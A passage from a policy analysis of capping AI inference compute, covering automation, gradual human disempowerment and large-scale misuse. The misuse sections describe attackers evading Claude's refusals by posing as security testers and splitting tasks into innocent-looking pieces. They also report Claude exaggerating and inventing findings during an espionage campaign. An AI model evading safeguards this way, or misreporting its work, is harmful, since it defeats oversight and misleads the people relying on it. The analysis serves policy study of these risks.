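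Beraja and Zorzi fitted a detailed version of the model to the US economy, including changes in occupational wages since 1980. The best policy is a temporary tax on investment in automation, which starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. The welfare of workers in automated jobs rises by the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19%, later generations lose 0.08%, and society as a whole gains 0.20%.

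The size of the gain is uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4%, 20 times the later estimate. The gain could be larger for AI than for earlier technologies if AI displaces people faster than they can change occupations. It could also be smaller, because displaced workers in the model move to an occupation that cannot be automated. If AI later automated that occupation too, some of them would lose the benefit of their retraining.

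Lehr and Restrepo (2024) also find in *Optimal Gradualism* that temporary taxes on trade and technology can raise welfare by making a transition more gradual, even after accounting for income taxes and assistance programmes. But in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning show that the best tax on robots may shrink as automation deepens, even as inequality grows.

These results support slowing automation modestly for a while, but they give much weaker support to a limit that raises the price of inference 18-fold. If Kokotajlo is right that existing models would take about 20 years to transform society as much as the internet did, capping training alone might bring automation close to the pace that Beraja and Zorzi recommend, which would reduce the need for a serving limit.

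### Harms that society is still learning about

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a different reason for going slowly. They model a technology that raises growth in every sector but may turn out to have very harmful effects, including mass unemployment. If the harm appears, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't go back. Gradual adoption is better because every year without a disaster makes one less likely.

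In their example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20%, and if it is, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear. By their formula, 20 years without harm would lower the estimated chance to about 8%, and 40 years would lower it to about 3%. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not abandon it, and that the harm would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong.

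These timescales depend on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate however little it uses the technology. That may be reasonable for some kinds of misuse, which researchers can study in advance. The assumption is less convincing for unemployment, since economists learn how AI affects jobs mainly by watching firms adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption could help society learn, and that this might justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

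In their model, firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Setting a separate tax for each sector would correct this. A single tax on all sectors would slow adoption but couldn't change which sectors adopt first, so it works fully only if the sectors that do the most harm to society also bear the most harm themselves. Banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe can do better than a single tax. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) also supports such rules, known as regulatory sandboxes, because they perform well whatever developers learn.

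Like the single tax, a cap on total deployment compute raises the price of an H100-hour by the same amount for everyone. To protect workers in a particular occupation, policymakers would have to restrict or tax AI in that occupation.

### Displacement so far

The clearest sign of displacement in the United States is among young workers. In an August 2026 update to Stanford's "Canaries" research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread displacement. The gap measures relative change, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If employment among the peers had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the exposed jobs. Employers can also create such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

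Remote work, rather than AI, may explain part of the gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, are also easy to do from home, and employers may hire fewer beginners when nobody is in the office to train them. A limit on deployment compute would not close any part of the gap that remote work caused.

Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment in September 2026. This is compatible with the Stanford result, since young people who miss out on jobs exposed to AI may take other work or stay in education. But it weakens the case that AI is already putting graduates out of work on a large scale.

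The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. This share doesn't measure how much work firms have automated, because a firm that uses AI to draft advertisements counts the same as one that has replaced half its staff with AI.

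On this evidence, the change is slow and concentrated among people starting their careers. A limit adopted in 2026 would therefore have protected few existing jobs, while users would have borne its cost immediately. The effect could differ with the much larger stock of chips due in 2027, and governments that waited for mass unemployment would act too late for many workers. This favours a limit that takes effect only if displacement speeds up, as long as governments can agree in advance on how to measure displacement.

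Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes a faster change in which people still have jobs to move to. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. In every scenario, employment moves from cognitive occupations to others, and wages grow more slowly in cognitive occupations and faster in others than they would without AI. Workers who have to change occupation would still face the problem that Beraja and Zorzi describe.

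### Mass job loss under a growth limit

The scenario *AI 2040* challenges the claim that limits protect jobs, because almost everyone in it stops working despite a cap on compute and robots. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, report that only 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs by 2036–37. By then, governments have paused AI at roughly the level of top human experts, but AI workers are cheaper and faster than people, and their number doubles once or twice a year.

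The AI Futures Project is recommending the plan, not predicting it, and is not trying to preserve employment. Kokotajlo would prefer AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last, because automating their own speeds up AI research.

The cap is also far too loose to keep people in work. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, who at 40 hours a week work as many hours as 24 million agents running nonstop. Those agents would need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 12 million if each hour of human work took ten agent-hours, as in the insurance example. The plan allows the United States 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, over 400 times the higher figure. To keep most knowledge workers in their jobs, a cap would have to be near or below 15 million H100-equivalents, the world's total in January 2026.

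The plan's permit price supports the same conclusion. If the $200,000 permit for one robot is a one-time payment and the robot works almost continuously for five years, the permit adds only about $4.60 to each hour of its work. A robot that was otherwise cheap to run would still cost less per hour than most American workers.

The permits would be much more useful as a source of income. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a blog post about the scenario, explains that governments auction them and fund a citizens' dividend with the proceeds. If the US government sold 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of some 340 million Americans. These numbers are speculative, but they show why people in the scenario can be materially well off without jobs. Kokotajlo is less sure about the social effects and expects enormous upheaval.

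### Taxes, retraining and income support

Without auctions, a serving limit gives the benefit of scarcity to whoever owns the chips. In the worked example with an elasticity of 1, operators would charge $9.50 an H100-hour instead of $4. They would earn as much from 4 million H100-equivalents as from 9.5 million without the limit, and their customers would get 58% less computing.

A government could collect that extra $5.50 by selling permits or by taxing each H100-hour. Either would raise about $190 billion a year if the 4 million H100-equivalents ran all year. If demand turned out higher than expected, a tax would let firms automate faster, whereas a cap would hold compute steady and let the price rise. This is the main advantage of a cap for someone who wants a guaranteed ceiling on compute.

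Taxing automation directly would be more precise than taxing or capping all inference, but such a tax is hard to define when the same AI subscription helps some employees and replaces others. A tax on compute is easier to collect, but it reduces the AI output that users get.

Income support helps displaced workers directly and lets firms keep using AI. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that their tax on automation benefits workers in automated jobs as much as wage supplements worth about $20,000 per worker would. Those supplements would cost far more in total than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign competition. The $190 billion from the example would cover about 9.5 million workers, though governments around the world would have to share it.

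Voters may also prefer ongoing payments. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, by Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, models what workers would choose by majority vote if they could pay themselves a partial basic income. In the model, the best long-run policy is to fund this income by taxing capital more heavily than labour. Unlike help designed for a temporary gap between jobs, such payments would still work if people never found new ones, but they would not restore any political influence people lost along with their work.

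Retraining depends on there being jobs to retrain for, so it fits Anthropic's scenarios, in which other occupations are hiring, much better than *AI 2040*, in which nearly all paid work disappears. Beraja and Zorzi note that existing programmes to help people into new work often have mixed results. Brookings, a think tank, sees promise in state policies such as a "right to retraining" and rules that keep a person involved in automated work, but says they are not yet widely understood.

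In principle, sufficient income support would remove Beraja and Zorzi's reason for slowing automation, because displaced workers would no longer need to borrow. But they doubt that governments can provide it, and they found that slowing automation still brought important gains even with generous social insurance. A temporary tax that helps fund income support would therefore help displaced workers more than a serving limit alone, unless automation became so fast that payments could not reach people in time.

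## Judging the effect on gradual human disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. It could happen even if people who lost their jobs to AI lived comfortably on income support. A limit on deployment compute might slow it by keeping AI scarce, so that firms and governments still needed human work. The case for a limit is much stronger for the economy than for culture or government, where AI can gain influence with little compute.

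### How people could lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the argument in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
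3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards conduct that harms people, AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others harder to correct.
6. If the losses continue everywhere, people may become unable to command resources or affect decisions, and eventually perhaps unable to secure their own survival.

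Ordinary competition is enough to disempower people gradually, even if no AI system seeks power. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical hammer manufacturer. Robots can make hammers far faster than its workers, and AI agents can run the business side. An owner who kept the human staff would presumably lose customers to a competitor that replaced them.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an 80,000 Hours interview that states have treated people well because they needed them. The usual comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Irwin and colleagues give Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and expect that a government living on taxes from AI would likewise lose its incentive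 to look after its people.

The claim that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty overstates the comparison. Saudi Arabia is rich and gives its citizens extensive benefits. But Saudi citizens can't vote out their government, so the example supports the narrower claim that people can have money without influence. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the outcome depends on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

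Customs that left people unable to work or feed themselves used to die out because the groups that followed them did badly. That check disappears once AI does the work. Tom Davidson, who doubts much of the gradual disempowerment argument, calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

The fifth step could make the process hard to reverse. Companies that grow rich on automation can lobby against rules that would slow it, and media written largely by AI may persuade voters that such rules are pointless. Voters would then have less money and be less inclined to object.

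### What a limit on compute would add

Kulveit and colleagues propose restricting how much AI systems may decide on their own in certain fields, what assets they may own and how far they may take part in markets. These measures would directly limit AI's share of activity, but the paper calls them stopgaps, and they do not include a limit on compute. The closest link in the literature between compute limits and disempowerment comes from Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre's limits target AI that combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence, because that combination would allow AI to replace people wholesale. The limits apply to each system separately, and Aguirre expects AI tools to be an enormous industry even with them in place.

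Nobody has tried a limit on deployment compute, and no published study appears to measure how the amount of deployment compute affects people's influence over institutions. The case that a limit would reduce disempowerment therefore rests on a chain of reasoning. A limit would make inference expensive, so firms would keep more human workers. Governments would then still depend on those workers' taxes and cooperation, so people would keep their bargaining power.

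At least the first part of that chain can be roughly estimated. If ten agent-hours replace one hour of human work, as in the insurance example, a limit of 4 million H100-equivalents would allow AI to do the work of about 34 million full-time employees. The 9.5 million H100-equivalents available under a training-only cap would allow it to do the work of 80 million. If the compute needed per task fell by two-thirds a year, 4 million H100-equivalents could do the work of 80 million employees after a little over nine months.

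The delay is longer if the unlimited fleet also keeps growing 3.3-fold each year. The limited fleet would then need about five years to match what the unlimited one could do after two. Both figures assume that operators use every chip to replace workers. Operators would probably cut the least valuable uses first, so the limit would preserve fewer jobs than these figures imply.

A serving limit does much less to restrain AI's influence on culture. If each H100-equivalent ran 20 agents at 50 tokens per second each, 4 million H100-equivalents could write more than 30,000 words a day for every person on Earth. Each person would need over two hours a day to read their share. AI could therefore produce most of what people read without coming near the limit.

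Replacing government staff would also take little compute. Replacing a million officials, again at ten agent-hours for each hour of work, would take about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the limited fleet. A government that wanted to stop relying on its staff could outbid most other users for that much compute.

People can also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before autonomous agents. If these teams win business and the assistants shape the values in their work, important work could drift away from what people want. An assistant needs much less compute than a full replacement, so a serving limit would prevent little of this drift.

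### What to measure

The most familiar sign of disempowerment is labour's share of income, the part of national income that people earn from work. Kulveit and colleagues give an older figure of about 60% for the United States. A fall would fit their argument, but the share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher rents. It can stay steady while a few highly paid people earn most of the wages.

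A government's reliance on wages is closer to the mechanism they describe:

share of revenue from wages = (labour share × tax rate on wages) ÷ total tax revenue as a share of income

Suppose a country taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%. With a labour share of 60%, the government collects 21% of national income, and 71% of that revenue comes from wages. If the labour share halves to 30%, it collects 18%, and only 42% of the revenue comes from wages. If the economy meanwhile grew by a sixth, the government would collect as much money as before and might not notice any problem, even though its budget would depend much less on whether its citizens worked.

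Human influence over decisions is harder to measure than tax revenue. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, a policy research institute, suggests in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that organisations track how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. A falling override rate can mean that the recommendations have improved or that people have stopped checking them. An organisation could find out which by inserting a few recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many its staff catch.

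Boudreaux and his colleague Alvin Moon also identified a kind of influence that override rates would miss. AI may choose which options people see, and people can't override its decision to leave out an option they never heard of. To detect this, a reviewer would need to work out the options independently in a sample of cases and compare them with the ones the AI presented.

If a serving limit works as its advocates hope, these signs should worsen more slowly under it than under a training-only cap. Chip shortages and export controls make compute scarcer in some countries than in others, so comparing those countries could be a rough substitute for an experiment. The comparison would provide only weak evidence, because the countries differ in many other ways.

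### Ownership, votes and time to react

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that they would lose economic power. He argues that people own the capital, so if AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of the chips they run on, and governments could tax the rest at more than 50%. He concedes that this leaves wealth concentrated among a small fraction of people, which he considers more likely than the disempowerment of everyone.

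In the discussion beneath the essay, Kulveit replies that property rights and taxes both depend on the state to enforce them. Duvenaud adds that someone who loses their savings can recover by working, but someone who lives entirely on investments can't. He also notes that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Davidson answers that such rules would keep AI systems out too, so the winners would be the people with access to the best investments. That seems right, and it supports his view that concentration is the more likely result.

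People would also keep their votes if their work were no longer needed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, argues that people could still elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute the income it generates. Retired people, for example, keep their rights after they stop working. But they have allies among workers, because many have working relatives and most workers expect to retire one day. If nobody's work were needed, the population would have no such allies.

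Kulveit replies that formal power need not be real power. British tax collectors still act in the king's name, but he no longer decides what they collect. One commenter objects that kings did not lose their powers through subtle drift. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The history therefore fits a violent takeover better than a gradual one.

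Kulveit has a stronger argument about whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the state as an institution, elected leaders might end up approving decisions they had little part in. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship. Davidson asks why leaders who saw themselves losing influence would not change the AI's goals. They might well, but the AI could then end up serving the president personally, and voting alone may not prevent that.

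Another objection is that a slow process leaves time to correct it. Davidson expects people to understand the problem much better as it unfolds and to have capable AI to help them respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for including feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. He expects conflict, organised resistance and changes in public attitudes long before people lose control.

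In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi replies that "gradual" may mean only a handful of years, which would leave little time to correct course. One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that people may also lose the will to do so, because a culture that admires handing decisions to AI could spread along with the technology. Davidson counters that economic, cultural and political power might equally reinforce one another in people's favour, because people start out with all three. Neither side has evidence about which way the feedback would run. People are already resisting AI, though, so a forecast that leaves this out is probably too pessimistic.

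Critics also disagree about how bad the outcome would be. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* expresses doubt that it would cause huge numbers of deaths and favours more targeted remedies than the usual ones. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a peaceful version in which people lose much of their relative wealth and authority but keep their legal rights. Davidson guesses that all people losing power while AI does what its owners intend is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

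### Who gets scarce compute

If concentration of power is the larger danger, a serving limit could make it worse. Suppose governments and a few large firms would use 2 million of the 9.5 million H100-equivalents available under a training-only cap. If a serving limit reduced the total to 4 million, these organisations could afford to keep their 2 million. Their share would rise from 21% to 50%, and everyone else's compute would fall by 73%. Small firms, newspapers and opposition parties would lose much of their access to AI, while the organisations they are supposed to compete with or hold to account would keep theirs.

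80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that AI could take meaningful political influence from almost everyone by replacing workers and giving some AI developers a large lead. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* describes concentrated control of data centres as a threat to the economic security and sovereignty of other countries, particularly in the European Union. A limit based on each country's existing capacity would preserve that imbalance for as long as the limit lasted.

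Advocates can fairly reply that a few companies already control most AI compute, and that a limit could come with rules about who may use it. For example, a rule that no user may hold more than 5% of the total would guarantee at least 20 users if all the compute were in use. Governments could also give everyone an equal, tradable allowance. Dividing the 4 million H100-equivalents among everyone on Earth would give each person about 14 minutes of one agent's time a day. People could sell their allowances, but the compute would then become concentrated among the largest buyers again unless the 5% rule also applied to them.

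The state is the hardest case for compute limits, since it would write the rules and probably exempt its own security agencies. Even a strict limit would not stop a government from replacing many of its officials with AI, because that takes only a small share of total compute. Laws that reserve certain decisions for humans, such as those on arrests and the use of force, address the problem more directly and reduce AI output much less.

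### Postponing the danger or removing it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way of ever regaining it. A temporary serving limit delays the loss, but has a lasting effect only if people use the delay to make sure they could still regain their influence after the limit ended.

One task would be to spread ownership before wages disappear. Davidson suggests that governments use taxes on AI to give everyone money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision each year. But paying every American $40,000 a year from a 5% return would require investments of $800,000 per person, or about $272 trillion in total, roughly nine times annual US GDP. A serving limit gives people more time to build up that wealth but also slows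 the growth that would pay for it.

Political protections cost less and could come sooner. Legislatures could require human review of important decisions, fund the staff to do it, and publish the measurements Boudreaux suggests. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive, and the same reasoning applies to these protections. People have the most power to demand such laws early on, because they can still strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders while their work is needed.

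According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo wants to use the decade gained under Plan A to solve alignment, distribute AI's benefits and avoid concentrating power. Plan A also shows why delay alone isn't enough, since almost everyone in the scenario stops working before the decade ends. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* says it is unclear what anyone could do about the risk, which weakens the case for accepting high economic costs to gain time. A government that adopted a limit without a list of reforms to complete would probably achieve only delay.

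The effect also depends on how a limit ends. If companies kept buying chips at the normal rate while serving capacity stayed at 4 million H100-equivalents, lifting the limit after one year could let it jump to 31.4 million. Workers would then face nearly eight times as much AI almost at once, and the gradual process that critics hope to correct would become sudden. Raising the limit in steps would avoid the jump. Governments could make each step conditional on progress with the reforms, although companies with idle chips would press them to go faster.

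## Judging the effect on large-scale misuse

Fraud is volume-limited misuse, because the harm grows with the number of messages a criminal can send, and so with the amount of inference. A biological attack is closer to knowledge-limited misuse, in which someone lacks expert advice and may need only a few good answers. A serving limit can restrain volume-limited misuse by making each message or attack more expensive, but it hardly affects knowledge-limited misuse, because a few answers take so little inference that someone could afford them at almost any price per unit.

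Some misuse starts on a small scale and becomes large-scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to produce ransomware and sold it. Such a program needs inference only when it is written, so running it uses none, however many victims it reaches.

### Cyberattacks on a smaller budget

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of how much AI cyberattacks improve with more inference. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher budget, an attempt cost about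 $10 on average and always less than $60.

AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so halving the larger budget would lower the success rate only from 30% to about 25%.

How much a limit hurts an attacker therefore depends on whether the attacker needs particular victims. Suppose a spy agency has 1 billion tokens and 20 specific targets. If it spends 50 million tokens on each, it breaks into six on average, and with half the tokens it still breaks into about five. A criminal who will rob anyone can use the same budget to spend 2 million tokens on each of 500 targets and break into 25. With half the tokens, the criminal would break into only 12 or 13.

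AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and it estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress at that limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of the model had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also captured a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10.

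Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but it came from a better model rather than a larger budget. In AISI's set of shorter tasks, Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time with only 2.5 million tokens. Better models therefore make a serving limit less effective against cyberattacks. A cap on training compute alone would prevent much of that improvement in models.

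The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which used a separate set of simulated networks, found that AI systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks but were far from reliable at carrying out whole attacks. Results varied widely between runs. This favours attackers who can make many attempts, although each failure gives defenders another chance to notice them.

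The best-documented real campaign probably used very little inference by industrial standards. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, at several operations per second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

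If the AI performed ten operations a second and each took 1,000 tokens, the campaign would have needed 200 agents on the illustrative figures, or about 10 H100-equivalents. A state could easily pay many times the present price for that much compute. The campaign's operators also had to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. More inference would not necessarily have removed that bottleneck.

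### Persuasion and fraud

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Oxford and AISI report four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three, participants rated a political position, discussed it with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. Elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

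AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This result gives little support for a limit on how fast AI systems run, because the slowed AI wrote at only about a sixtieth of the speed of the illustrative agent. No plausible serving limit would slow AI that much, though a rule about message length on chat services could.

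The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Anyone who wanted lasting influence over a population would probably have to keep talking to people, so persuasion looks like volume-limited misuse.

But the inference costs almost nothing. Six replies of 294 words come to about 2,350 tokens, which an agent on the illustrative figures writes in 47 seconds:

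cost per conversation = (47 seconds ÷ 20 agents per H100-equivalent) × price of an H100-second

At $4 an H100-hour, such a conversation costs about a quarter of a cent. At $100, the extreme price in the job automation example, it costs under 7 cents. If the model wrote ten times as many tokens while working out its replies, the conversation would still cost under a dollar at that price. Without the extra tokens, about 27 H100-equivalents could run a million such conversations a day.

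A serving limit therefore works only if harm grows with volume and inference is a large part of the cost of the misuse. For persuasion, the scarce resource is people's attention. The conversations in the political experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that how many people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive each message is.

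The same calculation applies to fraud that depends on conversation, such as the network of fake dating apps described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Talking to one victim every day for three months, in conversations of the same length, would cost about 24 cents in inference at $4 per H100-hour, or $6 at $100 per H100-hour. A fraudster who expected to steal thousands of dollars from just one victim in a hundred would continue even at the higher price.

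### Biology and the value of a few answers

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do difficult laboratory work. They randomly gave 77 of 153 novices access to the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus.

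Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence, the trial's main outcome, and the difference was not significant. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

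The participants' use of inference matters more than their success rate for judging a serving limit. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens over the whole study. Even if the model had written all of them, they would amount to about eight hours of one agent's time, costing $1.56 at $4 an H100-hour or $39 at $100. All 77 people together used at most 30 H100-hours. Heavier users were also no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyse.

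The trial provides little evidence about current models. Anthropic states that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give this assurance. In one of its 2026 cases, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in these cases intended harm. An hour of an agent's time costs 20 cents on the illustrative figures, or $2 if the model needs ten times as much compute.

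Letting models think longer might make this problem worse. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks can buy a lot of inference for each, so more models become good enough to help. But the evidence for biology is mixed. According to The Decoder, AISI found that success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the token budget went from 1 million to 10 million, while performance on medical questions stopped improving within the standard budget. Laboratory work may also gain little, because a model can't check a laboratory result by thinking about it. If Ord is right, a serving limit is still too loose to stop anyone from buying a few long answers.

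### Who gives up inference when the price rises

Suppose that illicit use is 0.1% of all inference and that a limit halves the total, from 9.5 million H100-equivalents to 4.75 million. Abusers start with 9,500. If demand as a whole has an elasticity of 1, the price doubles. What abusers then do depends on their own elasticity:

illicit compute after = illicit compute before × (new price ÷ old price)^(−abusers' elasticity)

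| Abusers' elasticity | Illicit compute after the limit (H100-equivalents) | Fall | Illicit share of all inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2,400 | 75% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 50% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | about 6,700 | 29% | 0.14% |
| 0.2 | about 8,300 | 13% | 0.17% |
| 0 | 9,500 | none | 0.20% |

Illicit use falls by half only if abusers respond to the price as much as other users do. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message may respond more strongly, while an extortionist probably responds much less. If an attempted break-in costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs about $33, so doubling the price adds about $33 to the cost of a crime that might bring in thousands.

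Some abusers do not pay for the AI they use. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A higher price would not have discouraged that attacker, and it would make stolen keys more valuable.

Harm may also fall by less than illicit compute does, because abusers give up their least profitable attempts first. The reduction would erode as each task came to need less compute. If compute per task fell by two-thirds a year, the rate assumed for jobs, the reduction would be gone in under eight months.

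A limit would reduce misuse more if providers rationed inference by something other than price. Providers short of chips might end free access first. An Iranian group in Anthropic's report developed malware through free accounts in 16 single-user organisations. Without free accounts, the group would have had to pay, which leaves records that investigators can follow. But a provider could demand payment details from suspicious users without cutting anyone else's inference.

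### Defensive uses

People who protect computer systems also need inference. AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems, and every model found something worth fixing. AISI expects that larger token budgets could reveal more. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage campaign.

Defenders with fixed budgets could lose more from a limit than attackers do. If a limit doubled the price of inference, a hospital with a fixed security budget could buy half as much. Attackers whose price elasticity of demand is 0.2 would cut their use by only 13%, so the ratio of the hospital's inference to theirs would fall by 43%. Defenders do have an advantage in that repairing a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update. Governments could reserve inference for such repairs at a small cost to other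 users.

A broader exemption for security work would be easy to abuse. The operators of the espionage campaign persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. To run an exemption safely, a provider would have to verify who its customers are, and if it can do that, it can also refuse service to attackers without a general limit on compute.

### Customer checks, account limits and classifiers

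A misuse classifier is a program that examines requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Suppose illicit use is 0.1% of the total, and a classifier blocks 90% of it but also wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate use. The classifier then stops about 11 hours of legitimate inference for every illicit hour. The serving limit in the example stops 999 legitimate hours for every illicit hour if abusers respond like everyone else, and nearly 4,000 if their elasticity is 0.2.

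In practice, people try to evade classifiers. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian group but did less well when the group split its work into small, innocent-looking pieces. The espionage campaign used the same tactic. A classifier that judges each request separately will miss some of this misuse, so providers also have to look for patterns across a customer's requests.

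AI developers close the accounts they identify as misusing their models. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure includes only the abusers Anthropic caught, and some abusers return after being banned. After Anthropic banned a platform that resold Claude access to virologists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, the operator returned within days under new identities. The platform also used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

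Safeguards that only partly succeed can still reduce the danger. Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on a potentially pandemic virus. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher had to use the weakest ones, which Anthropic judges gave only limited help, much of it clerical. A serving limit would have made no difference, since one person's questions take so little compute. The reselling platform exploited the gap between one company's safeguards and another's, and governments could narrow that gap by setting a common minimum.

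Per-account limits are suited to misuse that requires a large volume of output. A campaign of a million persuasive conversations a day produces about 2.35 billion tokens daily. If each account were limited to a million tokens a day, the campaign would need about 2,350 accounts, and identity checks would make that many hard to obtain. Few individual users would notice such a limit, though large businesses would need verified exemptions. The limit would do nothing to stop users from obtaining dangerous knowledge, because even the heaviest user in the biology trial averaged only about 36,000 tokens a session.

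A serving limit reduces misuse even when nobody recognises it, as it does with dangerous agents. This advantage would matter more if abusers were as sensitive to price as other users. Given the evidence about abusers' costs, better checks would need to stop only a modest extra share of illicit use to reduce misuse as much as a limit that halves all inference.

### Open models on private hardware

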